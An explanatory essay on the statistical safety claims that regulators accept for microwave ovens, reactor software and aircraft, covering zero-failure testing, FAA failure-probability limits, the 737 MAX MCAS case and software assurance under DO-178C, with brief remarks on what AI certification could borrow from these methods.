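# Statistical safety claims that regulators accept, and what AI certification could borrow from them

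## Kinds of statistical safety claim and how much testing each needs

A statistical safety claim is a statement, based on a sample of a system's behaviour, about how often the system will fail or how far its outputs will be from the correct values. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and automated cars submit such claims to regulators as part of certification, the process that decides whether a product meets the safety requirements for sale or use. Regulators sometimes accept the figure, sometimes require other evidence as well, and for some systems reject it altogether. Developers and researchers now propose similar figures for AI systems, whose behaviour nobody can fully derive from their design, so it matters which figures regulators have accepted in other industries and why.

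### Deductive and statistical evidence

Statistical evidence is a sample of a system's behaviour, used to estimate how often the system will fail. Deductive evidence is an argument from the design or specification that a failure cannot happen, or that the designers have guarded against it. Household microwave ovens require both kinds of evidence.

The main hazard with a microwave oven is that it could keep running with its door open. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Microwave ovens* section requires every oven to have at least two safety interlocks, devices that stop the microwaves when the door opens. No failure of a single mechanical or electrical component may disable all of them, and if a monitored interlock fails, a monitor must shut the oven down until someone repairs it. An engineer can check much of this without switching on an oven or using a failure rate, by assuming on the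 wiring diagram that each component fails in turn and tracing whether power can still reach the tube that generates the microwaves.

Under the US Food and Drug Administration's *Guide for Preparing Reports on Radiation Safety of Microwave Ovens* (1985), manufacturers report how many ovens they put through endurance tests and for how many cycles. Each year they also report, for every model, the number of ovens built, the number sampled, the average leakage and the number of interlock failures.

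Either kind of evidence can miss a fault. *Incident of Open Door Microwave Oven Operation Caused by a Loose Connector*, a letter from Robert Britain of the FDA's radiation bureau to all oven makers, describes an oven in which a connector came off its terminal, touched the next terminal and welded itself there. That one fault bypassed every interlock. Tracing the intended wiring would not reveal this path, because it was not in the design. The manufacturer then examined more than 2,500 unsold ovens, and the bureau judged the incident isolated. But if all 2,500 were sound, the arithmetic below shows that as many as 1 oven in 830 could still have the fault, and inspecting unsold ovens may miss connectors that come loose only with use. The letter's remedies were mostly deductive: covering the connectors with plastic, anchoring the wires, and spacing the terminals so that a loose wire cannot reach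 the wrong one.

### Four kinds of claim

*Software for Dependable Systems* (US National Research Council, 2007) argues that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim must specify the respects and conditions it covers. Regulators encounter four kinds of claim.

A failure rate is the expected number of defined failures per hour, mile, demand or case. The best-known example is the aircraft target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The right unit depends on how the system is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, match a rate per hour to equipment that controls something continuously, and a probability of failure on demand to equipment that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shut-down system. They add that safety-related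 failures of flight controls are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible. A longer flight spreads the same two dangerous phases over more hours, which lowers its failure rate per hour without making the flight safer.

Some claims add a confidence bound to a performance figure. The bound is a limit calculated from test data, using a method that gives a correct limit in a stated share of repeated tests. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a utility that offered to show, with 99 percent confidence, that its reactor shut-down software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The 99.999 percent reliability target for emergency drug injectors is the same kind of claim.

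A coverage claim is a claim that a stated share of outputs fall within a stated error limit, or contain the true answer. The maker of a glucose meter might claim that 95 percent of readings fall within 15 percent of the laboratory value. This claim doesn't limit how wrong the other 5 percent of readings can be.

The fourth kind is a comparison with a human or an older system. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot could lower the risk. Operators of driverless cars make the same sort of claim when they compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers. A comparison replaces a fixed acceptance criterion (a level of remaining risk declared tolerable in advance) with a baseline. Somebody then has to measure the baseline under the same conditions as the new system and with the same definition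 of a failure.

### The zero-failure test

The simplest test of a failure probability is to run the system many times and see no failures at all. Suppose the system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to claim, with confidence C, that the failure probability is below p chooses n so that a system failing at exactly that rate would get through with a probability of no more than 1 − C:

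(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, and therefore n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and ln(0.01) about −4.6, the required number of failure-free trials is roughly 3/p at 95 percent confidence and 4.6/p at 99 percent. Conversely, after n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet had a serious adverse event with a procedure. After 100 operations without a death, for example, the 95 percent upper limit on the risk of death is still about 3 percent.

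| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence | Time for one unit at 95%, if a trial is an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 12 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion | 342,000 years |

Showing that a system is ten times safer takes ten times as much testing. How long the testing takes depends on the system. A reactor's shut-down software may face very few real demands in its life, but a simulator can present it with thousands. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, observe that a flight-control computer already receives ten or more inputs a second, which leaves little room to speed up a test.

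Passing is also harder than it appears from the table. If the requirement is a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000, a system with a true probability of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. For a system with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 74 percent. Developers who plan on a zero-failure test therefore need a system much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing.

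The four kinds of claim therefore need very different amounts of testing. For the glucose meter, a reading outside the limit counts as a failure and p is 0.05, so 59 readings without a failure would be enough. A real test would allow some failures and use a larger sample. Comparisons are among the claims that need the most testing when the improvement is modest. Suppose humans are known to fail on exactly 1 case in 1,000, and a new system fails half as often. A test of 20,000 cases that allows up to 12 failures would pass the new system about four times in five, and would pass a system no better than the humans about 4 percent of the time. If the human rate is estimated from a sample, the test has to be even larger.

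### What one failure does to the requirement

If a test fails, the claim can in principle still be made, but it takes more tests. One failure raises the number of tests required at 95 percent confidence from about 3/p to about 4.7/p. In the reactor case, at 99 percent confidence, one failure raises it from 4,603 demands to 6,636, and nine failures would raise it to 18,779.

In practice, nobody would license a reactor's shut-down software with a known fault, so the utility has to fix it. It is then not obvious how much testing the repaired version needs. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test, giving no credit for earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright object that this also ignores earlier failures, and that any system given the same test often enough will eventually pass it.

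Their alternative is Bayesian. It represents uncertainty about the failure probability as a probability distribution and updates it with each result. A failure on the 1,000th demand raises the next requirement to 5,635 clean demands, and a failure on the first raises it to 6,634. A failure on the 4,602nd demand, at the end of the Bayesian version of the test, reduces it to 2,033. Littlewood and Wright are uneasy about this last result and prefer to require a stated probability of no failures over a stated number of future demands. Under that requirement, a failure at any point makes the next test longer than the original.

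They give no credit for the repair itself. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, so removing one fault may improve reliability very little. A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, a possibility Littlewood and Wright admit their model leaves out.

### What 95 percent confidence means

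The 95 percent describes the testing method. If a system's true failure probability is p or higher, the zero-failure test will wrongly pass it at most 5 times in 100. The chance that a system which has passed is safe may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what share of the systems tested are unsafe.

Suppose 1,000 systems take the 2,995-trial test. Of these, 900 fail on average once in 1,000 trials, just missing the requirement, and the other 100 never fail. All 100 good systems pass, but so do about 45 of the bad ones, so nearly a third of the systems that pass are bad. If only 10 of the 1,000 were bad, then with the same test and confidence level, about 1 in 2,000 of the systems that pass would be bad.

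Anyone who wants a probability about one particular system must first state how likely each possible failure probability seemed before the test. Statisticians call this a prior distribution. Littlewood and Wright used a prior that treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. They found that after 4,602 demands without a failure, one fewer than the ordinary method requires, it is 99 percent probable that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. That result may not hold under a different prior, and a regulator who has seen many such systems fail would have good reason to use one.

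Treating an upper bound as an estimate can understate or overstate the risk. The reactor test left a 1 percent probability that the true failure rate was somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and certain failure, so Littlewood and Wright call it "dangerously misleading" to carry on as if the rate were 1 in 1,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious upper bound can also backfire when someone uses it in a further calculation or decision. Suppose one operation has been done 3,000 times without a death and a newer one 100 times without a death. The upper bounds on the risk of death are 0.1 percent and 3 percent. Although neither operation has caused a death, a hospital that used these bounds as the actual risks would judge the newer one thirty times as deadly.

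Running without failure is also weaker evidence of future reliability than most people expect. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer with no prior knowledge of a system sees it run for some period without failure, the chance that it will run equally long again without failure is only 50%. After 1,000 failure-free hours, for example, that observer should put the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 hours at 50%.

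### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

Butler and Finelli argue that software can have a probability of failure because the inputs it receives from the world are random. The software itself does not wear out, and given the same input in the same state it does the same thing. The randomness of the inputs makes the formula usable, but only if the trials are independent with a constant chance of failure, the system stays unchanged, someone notices the failures, and the tests match real use.

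Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, think these conditions seldom hold for software. Runs are not independent if the program carries state over from one to the next. Their example is a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run. After 65,535 clean runs, the rule of three puts the failure probability below about 1 in 22,000, but the next run is certain to fail. For the same reason, running a million copies for an hour each is no substitute for running one copy for a million hours.

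The second condition means that new software versions or hardware reset the count to zero unless the maker can justify keeping the old data. For a product with frequent updates, this may be the condition that adds the most testing. The result also depends on noticing failures. If the checker misses half of them, the true upper limit is twice the calculated one. This was a small worry for the reactor software, where both sides accepted that they could tell whether each demand had led to a correct shut-down, but it is a larger one wherever the right answer is a matter of opinion.

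The last condition concerns the operational profile, which is the conditions and inputs that a system meets in real use and how often it meets each. The reactor testers built theirs in two stages. They chose a type of emergency, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, then details such as the size and place of the break, each with its estimated probability in service. A profile can leave something out without anyone realising. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then failed on 29 February 2020. The misleading result comes from the sample rather than the formula, because four years without a leap day don't fairly represent the calendar, which few testers would have thought of beforehand.

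Edwin Miller of the FDA wrote to microwave oven manufacturers that a laboratory worker had used a household oven to heat corrosive chemicals. The vapours damaged both interlock switches and the monitor, and the oven ran with its door open. Tests with food or water would not have predicted this failure, and neither would an analysis that considers the failure of only one component at a time.

Daniels and Tudor's examples show how much a tester has to know before using the method, but they do not refute it. The method suited the reactor software unusually well because demands were rare and far apart, the simulator could reproduce them, and the outcomes were easy to judge.

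### Average and worst-case performance

Even a perfect operational profile gives only an average failure probability, and some users can face a much higher one. Suppose 95 percent of a system's uses come from a group for whom it fails once in 10,000 uses, and 5 percent from a group for whom it fails once in 100. The overall failure probability is about 1 in 1,700, which meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, but the smaller group's failure probability is ten times that limit.

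A zero-failure test drawn from this mix would contain only about 150 trials from the smaller group. If all 150 passed, the 95 percent upper limit on that group's failure probability would be about 2 percent, or about 20 times the claimed 1 in 1,000. To support the claim for this group separately, the tester needs 2,995 trials from it alone, or nearly 60,000 from the general mix. The average also depends on the mix of uses. If the smaller group grew to half of all uses, the overall failure probability would rise to about 1 in 200 with no change to the system.

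Coverage claims have the same weakness. Marginal coverage, the average over all cases, can be 95 percent while one group of patients has much lower coverage. A regulator who cares about the worst-off group has to name that group in advance and ask for a sample of it.

### Who decides, and with what force

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the deciding authority for aviation in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the authority in the EU. The FDA decides on medical devices sold in the United States. In Europe and many countries elsewhere, a national type-approval authority must approve a new type of vehicle before sale, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards.

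These bodies work with documents that are not equally binding. Laws and regulations are mandatory, so an oven without two interlocks is illegal to sell in the United States. Guidance sets out what the regulator thinks will satisfy the law. In its letters to oven makers, the FDA mostly uses the words "recommend" and "request", and a manufacturer may meet the rule another way if it can persuade the agency. An industry standard is voluntary until a law, a regulator or a customer adopts it. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) includes a door endurance test in its microwave oven standard, but it can only recommend that countries adopt the standard. Standards may also draw on regulation, as when the American testing company UL took its leakage limit for ovens from the FDA.

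The same test can therefore count for much more in one field than in another. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table of failure-free demands from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. To support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the table gives 3,000 demands at 95 percent confidence and 4,600 at 99 percent, which are the rounded results of the zero-failure formula. But the table is in an annex that is informative rather than normative, so a manufacturer can comply with the standard without meeting those numbers.

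## Aircraft equipment: one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is also guidance rather than law. The US rule on aircraft equipment, section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires every catastrophic failure condition on an airliner to be "extremely improbable" and not to result from a single failure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an FAA advisory circular, gives the number as part of one acceptable way to comply with the rule. No test before certification could demonstrate a rate this low, so manufacturers calculate it, and the FAA accepts the calculation only alongside other evidence.

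### Severity classes and their limits

A failure condition is a dangerous or inconvenient state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all cockpit displays. Engineers work out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or malfunctioned, and assign each resulting condition to one of five classes. The class determines how rare the condition has to be.

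| Class | Typical effect | Required rarity | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ |
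| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The larger number in each range is the limit, and any smaller probability passes. A major condition may occur up to about once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵), and each further step in severity makes the limit 100 times stricter. The limits are approximate, and for the two strictest, the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit.

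The average probability per flight hour is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Engineers usually calculate the probability for a flight of average length and divide by that length. For dangers that exist only at take-off or landing, the FAA applies the limit per flight instead. A fault that causes a crash on 5 landings in a billion therefore exceeds the limit, although on ten-hour flights it averages 0.5 crashes per billion hours.

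### Where the figure came from

The circular traces the figure to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10 percent of those accidents resulted from the design of aircraft systems. It concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours.

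Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check this total proved impractical. The authority instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982. The acceptance criterion came from the accident record of the time, a rough estimate and an assumed count, without regard to what anyone could test. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service, but says it is not a goal for the accident rate.

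The limit applies to each failure condition separately. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years will fly 75 million hours. A condition exactly at the limit has about a 7 percent chance of ever occurring in that fleet. If an aircraft type had 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the fleet would have seven or eight catastrophic failures on average.

### Calculating a rate that nobody observes

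The same fleet would need 1,000 years to fly the three billion failure-free hours that would support the claim directly. Component failures are much easier to observe. If a component fails once in 100,000 hours and each aircraft carries one, the fleet will have about 30 failures a year, enough for a reasonable estimate of the rate.

Engineers combine these rates in a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the failure condition and works down to the component failures that could cause it. They add the probabilities when any one of several failures is enough to cause the condition, and multiply them when all the failures have to happen and are independent.

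Suppose an aircraft has two control channels and crashes only if both fail on the same flight. Each fails once in 100,000 hours, the flight lasts two hours, and the crew confirms before take-off that both are working.

- The probability that a given channel fails during the flight is 2 × 10⁻⁵.
- The probability that both fail is (2 × 10⁻⁵)², or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.
- Dividing by two hours gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, or one crash in five billion hours.

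The design meets the limit with components that are only moderately reliable. The component failure rates are statistical evidence, but the claim that both channels have to fail is deduced from the design.

Errors in the rates multiply too. The FAA warns that component data are rarely precise enough for accurate estimates. If both channels fail three times as often as estimated, the crash rate is nine times the estimate, at 1.8 × 10⁻⁹.

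### Failures with a shared cause

The multiplication is valid only if the two channels fail independently. If 1 percent of each channel's failures come from something that disables both, such as a lost power supply or a fluid leak, both channels fail together once in 10 million hours. That is 500 times the rate in the fault tree and 100 times the limit, even though each channel is as reliable as before.

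The system would stay within the limit only if shared causes accounted for no more than about 1 in 10,000 channel failures. Service data can't realistically show this. By the zero-failure formula, supporting the claim with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 channel failures, none of them from a shared cause. At one failure per 100,000 hours, those would take three billion hours of operation to accumulate, as many as a direct test of the billion-hour claim would need.

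Manufacturers therefore have to argue from the design that the channels fail independently, and the circular describes three studies that support this argument. A zonal safety analysis checks each area of the aircraft for equipment that could damage or interfere with its neighbours. A particular risk analysis traces the effects of events such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or lightning. A common mode analysis looks for mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect both channels. A second copy of an AI model would be a poor check on the first because both copies share any error in design or training.

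If a manufacturer cannot show that two failures are independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure. If their combined effect would be catastrophic, the design breaks the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however low the calculated probability.

### Failures that nobody notices

The fault tree also assumed that both channels were working at take-off. That assumption can be wrong because of latent failures, which nobody detects when they happen, such as a fault in a backup that the crew rarely uses. The longer the interval between checks, the more likely the backup is to have already failed. If it fails on average once in 100,000 hours and mechanics check it every 100 hours, the probability that it has failed reaches 1 in 1,000 just before the check.

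The circular gives an example with these odds. If a latent failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the remaining component can fail no more than about once in a million hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. If the remaining component fails once in 100,000 hours, the probability of the latent failure can be no more than 1 in 10,000. For the backup above, that would require a check every 10 hours.

Until 2024, US rules allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft in which a latent failure and one further failure could together cause a catastrophe. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised section 25.1309, requires the manufacturer of such an aircraft to show first that adding more protection is impractical. The latent failures that could combine with any one active failure must then have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000, the only numerical probability in section 25.1309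 itself. Once a latent failure is present, the chance of a catastrophe from any further failure must be remote, which means at most about 10⁻⁵ per hour.

A pair of failures can therefore meet the overall limit and still be unacceptable. In one of the FAA's examples, two failures have a combined probability of one in a billion, but the latent one has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present. The total is low only because the other component is very reliable. On 4 flights in 1,000, the aircraft would be a single failure away from catastrophe without anyone knowing.

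### What the calculation cannot establish

The FAA normally rejects a design in which the failure of a single component would be catastrophic, however low that component's measured failure rate. It makes exceptions where the failure is so physically implausible that any experienced person would rule it out, or where it would be catastrophic only in extremely remote conditions. Manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue that a failure is implausible.

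For combinations of failures, the FAA considers a quantitative analysis alone generally insufficient. Meeting the numerical target is "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ doesn't override experience showing that a failure condition can happen. The FAA can also accept a very simple, conventional system without any calculation, based on engineering judgement and the system's service record.

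Some inputs are much less certain than component rates. The circular lists accepted probabilities for weather and flight conditions, and it gives two for a flight condition that requires a stall warning. The figure from in-service observation is 1 in 100 flights, and the figure from a Netherlands Aerospace Centre study is 4 in a million. The calculated danger from a faulty stall-warning system could differ by a factor of 2,500 depending on which figure an engineer uses.

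Other inputs have no accepted probability. For design mistakes in complex systems, including software, the FAA relies on development assurance, meaning planned reviews, tests and records. It also considers it infeasible to quantify the probability of errors by pilots or mechanics. If specialists agree that the crew will recognise a failure and can respond without excessive workload, the analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly, which in effect sets an unknown probability of success to 100 percent. A safety case for an AI system would have the same weakness if it assumed that a human supervisor always catches the system's errors.

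### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. In its review, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second. If the pilots reversed an MCAS command and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

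Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The company assumed that pilots would notice the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls, and would correct the problem immediately. If the stabilizer kept moving, Boeing expected them to follow an existing procedure and switch off its electric motor. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had also assumed a correct response within three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

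The classification determined how much evidence Boeing needed. On the scale above, the probability limit for a major condition is 10,000 times higher than the limit for a catastrophic one. The aviation website AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that a major condition did not require a fault tree or a detailed study of how each part could fail. If Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited, without any probability calculation, a design in which one faulty sensor could cause it.

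Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots were therefore spared the distractions that the false readings caused on the real flights, where they also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Indonesian investigators also found that Boeing had not tested repeated activations or the full stabilizer movement that MCAS could command at low speed, the aviation website AirlineRatings reported. An international panel of regulators concluded that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it submitted to the FAA, according to Reuters.

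The NTSB describes three flights with a false sensor reading. On the first, a Lion Air crew noticed the automatic nose-down movements, switched off the stabilizer motor and completed the flight. On that aircraft's next flight, on 29 October 2018, a different crew faced more than 20 nose-down commands in six minutes. They countered all but the last few, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently switched off the motor, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and flight data suggest they later switched the motor back on. All 157 people on board died.

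Suppose a sensor gave a false high reading once in 100,000 hours. The resulting crashes would stay within one in a billion hours only if crews failed to recover from at most 1 in 10,000 of those readings. Two of these three crews lost their aircraft. Investigators studied these flights because of the crashes, so the flights can't be used to estimate how often crews fail, but two losses in three are very hard to reconcile with a rate of 1 in 10,000. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed".

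The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop better ways to check assumptions about pilots. Under the 2024 circular, manufacturers who rely on a crew response should verify that pilots will recognise the problem and can reasonably be expected to act in time. They should also consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, and should not substitute crew action for sound design. But the FAA still has no accepted way to estimate the probability of crew error, so a response that passes these checks counts as certain in the calculation.

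## Aircraft software: why regulators give it no failure rate

The fault tree for an aircraft system normally includes failure rates for sensors, pumps and power supplies, but none for software errors. DO-178C, the aviation software standard published by the American standards body RTCA in 2011, grades software by level. Daniels and Tudor quote its warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". DO-178C also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as how quickly testers find defects, because its drafters had no confidence in the available methods. The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours therefore applies to a calculation that excludes software errors.

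### Development assurance in place of a rate

The FAA's circular on system design defines a failure as an event that stops a part from working as intended. An error is a mistake, for example in a requirement, a design or a line of code. An error can cause a failure, but the FAA doesn't count it as one.

Manufacturers can find errors in a simple system by inspection and exhaustive testing. In a complex system, there may be too many tests to run, or nobody may be able to list all the states the system can enter. The circular then allows development assurance, in which the manufacturer writes down every requirement, including those that arise from interactions between systems, and checks that the requirements are complete and correct. The manufacturer also verifies that the design meets them and that a fault in one part can't spread to others.

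The rigour of this work depends on how serious a malfunction could be. DO-178C has five levels, from A for software that could cause a catastrophe to E for software with no effect on safety. At level C, tests must execute every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Regulators do not assign level A software a lower failure rate than level C software, even though it gets more scrutiny.

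Daniels and Tudor defend this approach by its record. They write that in nearly 30 years, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements correctly. This record is impressive, but it excludes accidents caused by faulty requirements. When an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, one factor was a requirement that delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear legs carried weight. In the two 737 MAX crashes, the MCAS software also did what its requirements specified.

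A good safety record for past aircraft also doesn't show that a new type will be safe. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by Chambers (2025), quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini about this. Strigini writes that the FAA can see in retrospect that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but at certification it has to judge whether a new type will be one of the rare exceptions.

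### How long a direct test would take

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, set out the main statistical argument for giving software no rate. If a program fails on each input with probability p and receives K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ, or about Ktp when the result is small.

Suppose a flight-control program reads ten inputs a second and may fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. It reads 360,000 inputs on each flight, so p, the probability that it fails on any one input, can be at most 10⁻⁹ ÷ 360,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

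A program that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one unit, the average wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years. Butler and Finelli consider ten units about the most that anyone can usually afford, and testing that many would reduce the wait to 114,000 years. With 10,000 units it would still be 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

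The argument that testing would take too long applies only to extremely low failure rates. If a program's worst effect is a major failure condition, the limit is one failure in 100,000 hours. Supporting that rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, or four months of running 100 units at once. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to this software either, so test length can't be the only reason regulators don't accept one.

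### Why debugging data do not shorten the test

Developers also collect data while they debug a program. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failures they have seen and fixed, then extends the curve to predict how reliable the program will become.

Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale the points lay roughly along a straight line, which they extended to estimate that the program would meet the flight-control requirement after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would show up only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, and finding it would take an average of 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the line stays straight far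 beyond the data.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so the remaining faults take longer to find and fixing each one improves reliability less.

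### Slow systems that can be tested quickly

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use. These systems need fewer tests, and if each test is quick, the total testing time can be manageable. Their table assumes the same limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and 0.1 seconds per test.

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time to the first failure |
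|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They were not optimistic about using this exception, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody has to check the answers. It could still matter for AI. A system that makes one safety-related decision a day would qualify if testers could generate realistic cases and judge the answers at a rate of ten per second.

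Computers have since made this kind of testing much cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observe that engineers can now run very large simulated tests. The main doubts then concern the test equipment and the oracle, which decides whether an answer is correct.

### What failure-free operation adds to a prior belief

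In practice, nobody judges new software from test results alone, so Littlewood and Strigini asked in their 1993 paper how much a test should add to what an observer already believes. In a simple case of their formula, each failure-free hour adds one hour to the observer's median estimate of the time to the next failure. An observer who starts with an estimate of one million hours and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should raise it to 1,001,000 hours, so almost all of the final confidence comes from what the observer believed before the test.

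Such a strong prior belief could come from the record of the development method. Suppose a company has used a method on n products and all of them met the requirement. For an observer who began with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next product will also meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the eleventh still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because software projects differ and developers have little data on whether earlier products met such strict requirements.

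Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the good practice in the DO-178 standards "fall[s] far short of providing the assurance needed". This criticism is right if development assurance is supposed to show a failure rate of one in a billion hours. DO-178C makes no such claim, but the FAA is then requiring a failure rate for the hardware without knowing whether the software is equally reliable. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that some people were citing arguments like theirs to defend the practice the two had criticised, reasoning that certifying software without showing that rate must be correct because nobody can demonstrate it.

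### Several versions of one program

A second control channel makes a hardware failure much less dangerous, so engineers have tried the same approach with software. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification and the system acts on the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently once in a million executions, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion.

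In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the tests.

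If versions with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test in about 126 of the million tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, and in two of them eight versions failed. The common faults appeared at both universities, so copying is an unlikely explanation. For example, to check whether three points lay on a straight line, some programmers tested for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees.

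The experiment used one problem and programs of about 1,000 lines or fewer. Knight and Leveson didn't conclude that extra versions are useless. In a later analysis of the same data, cited by Daniels and Tudor, Les Hatton found that a majority vote among three versions was on average 5 to 9 times as reliable as a single version. If the versions had failed independently at their average rate of 0.0007, the vote would have been nearly 500 times as reliable.

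As with hardware channels, testing can't show that software versions fail independently when failure rates are very low. Butler and Finelli point out that if two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures.

Daniels and Tudor report that EASA said at a meeting that, for flight controls, it would not rely on development and quality assurance alone to prevent a common error from causing total loss of control. They add that the FAA took a different view and that the two agencies were trying to agree. Using different versions of the software is a reasonable extra defence, but a manufacturer can't multiply the versions' failure rates as if the versions failed independently.

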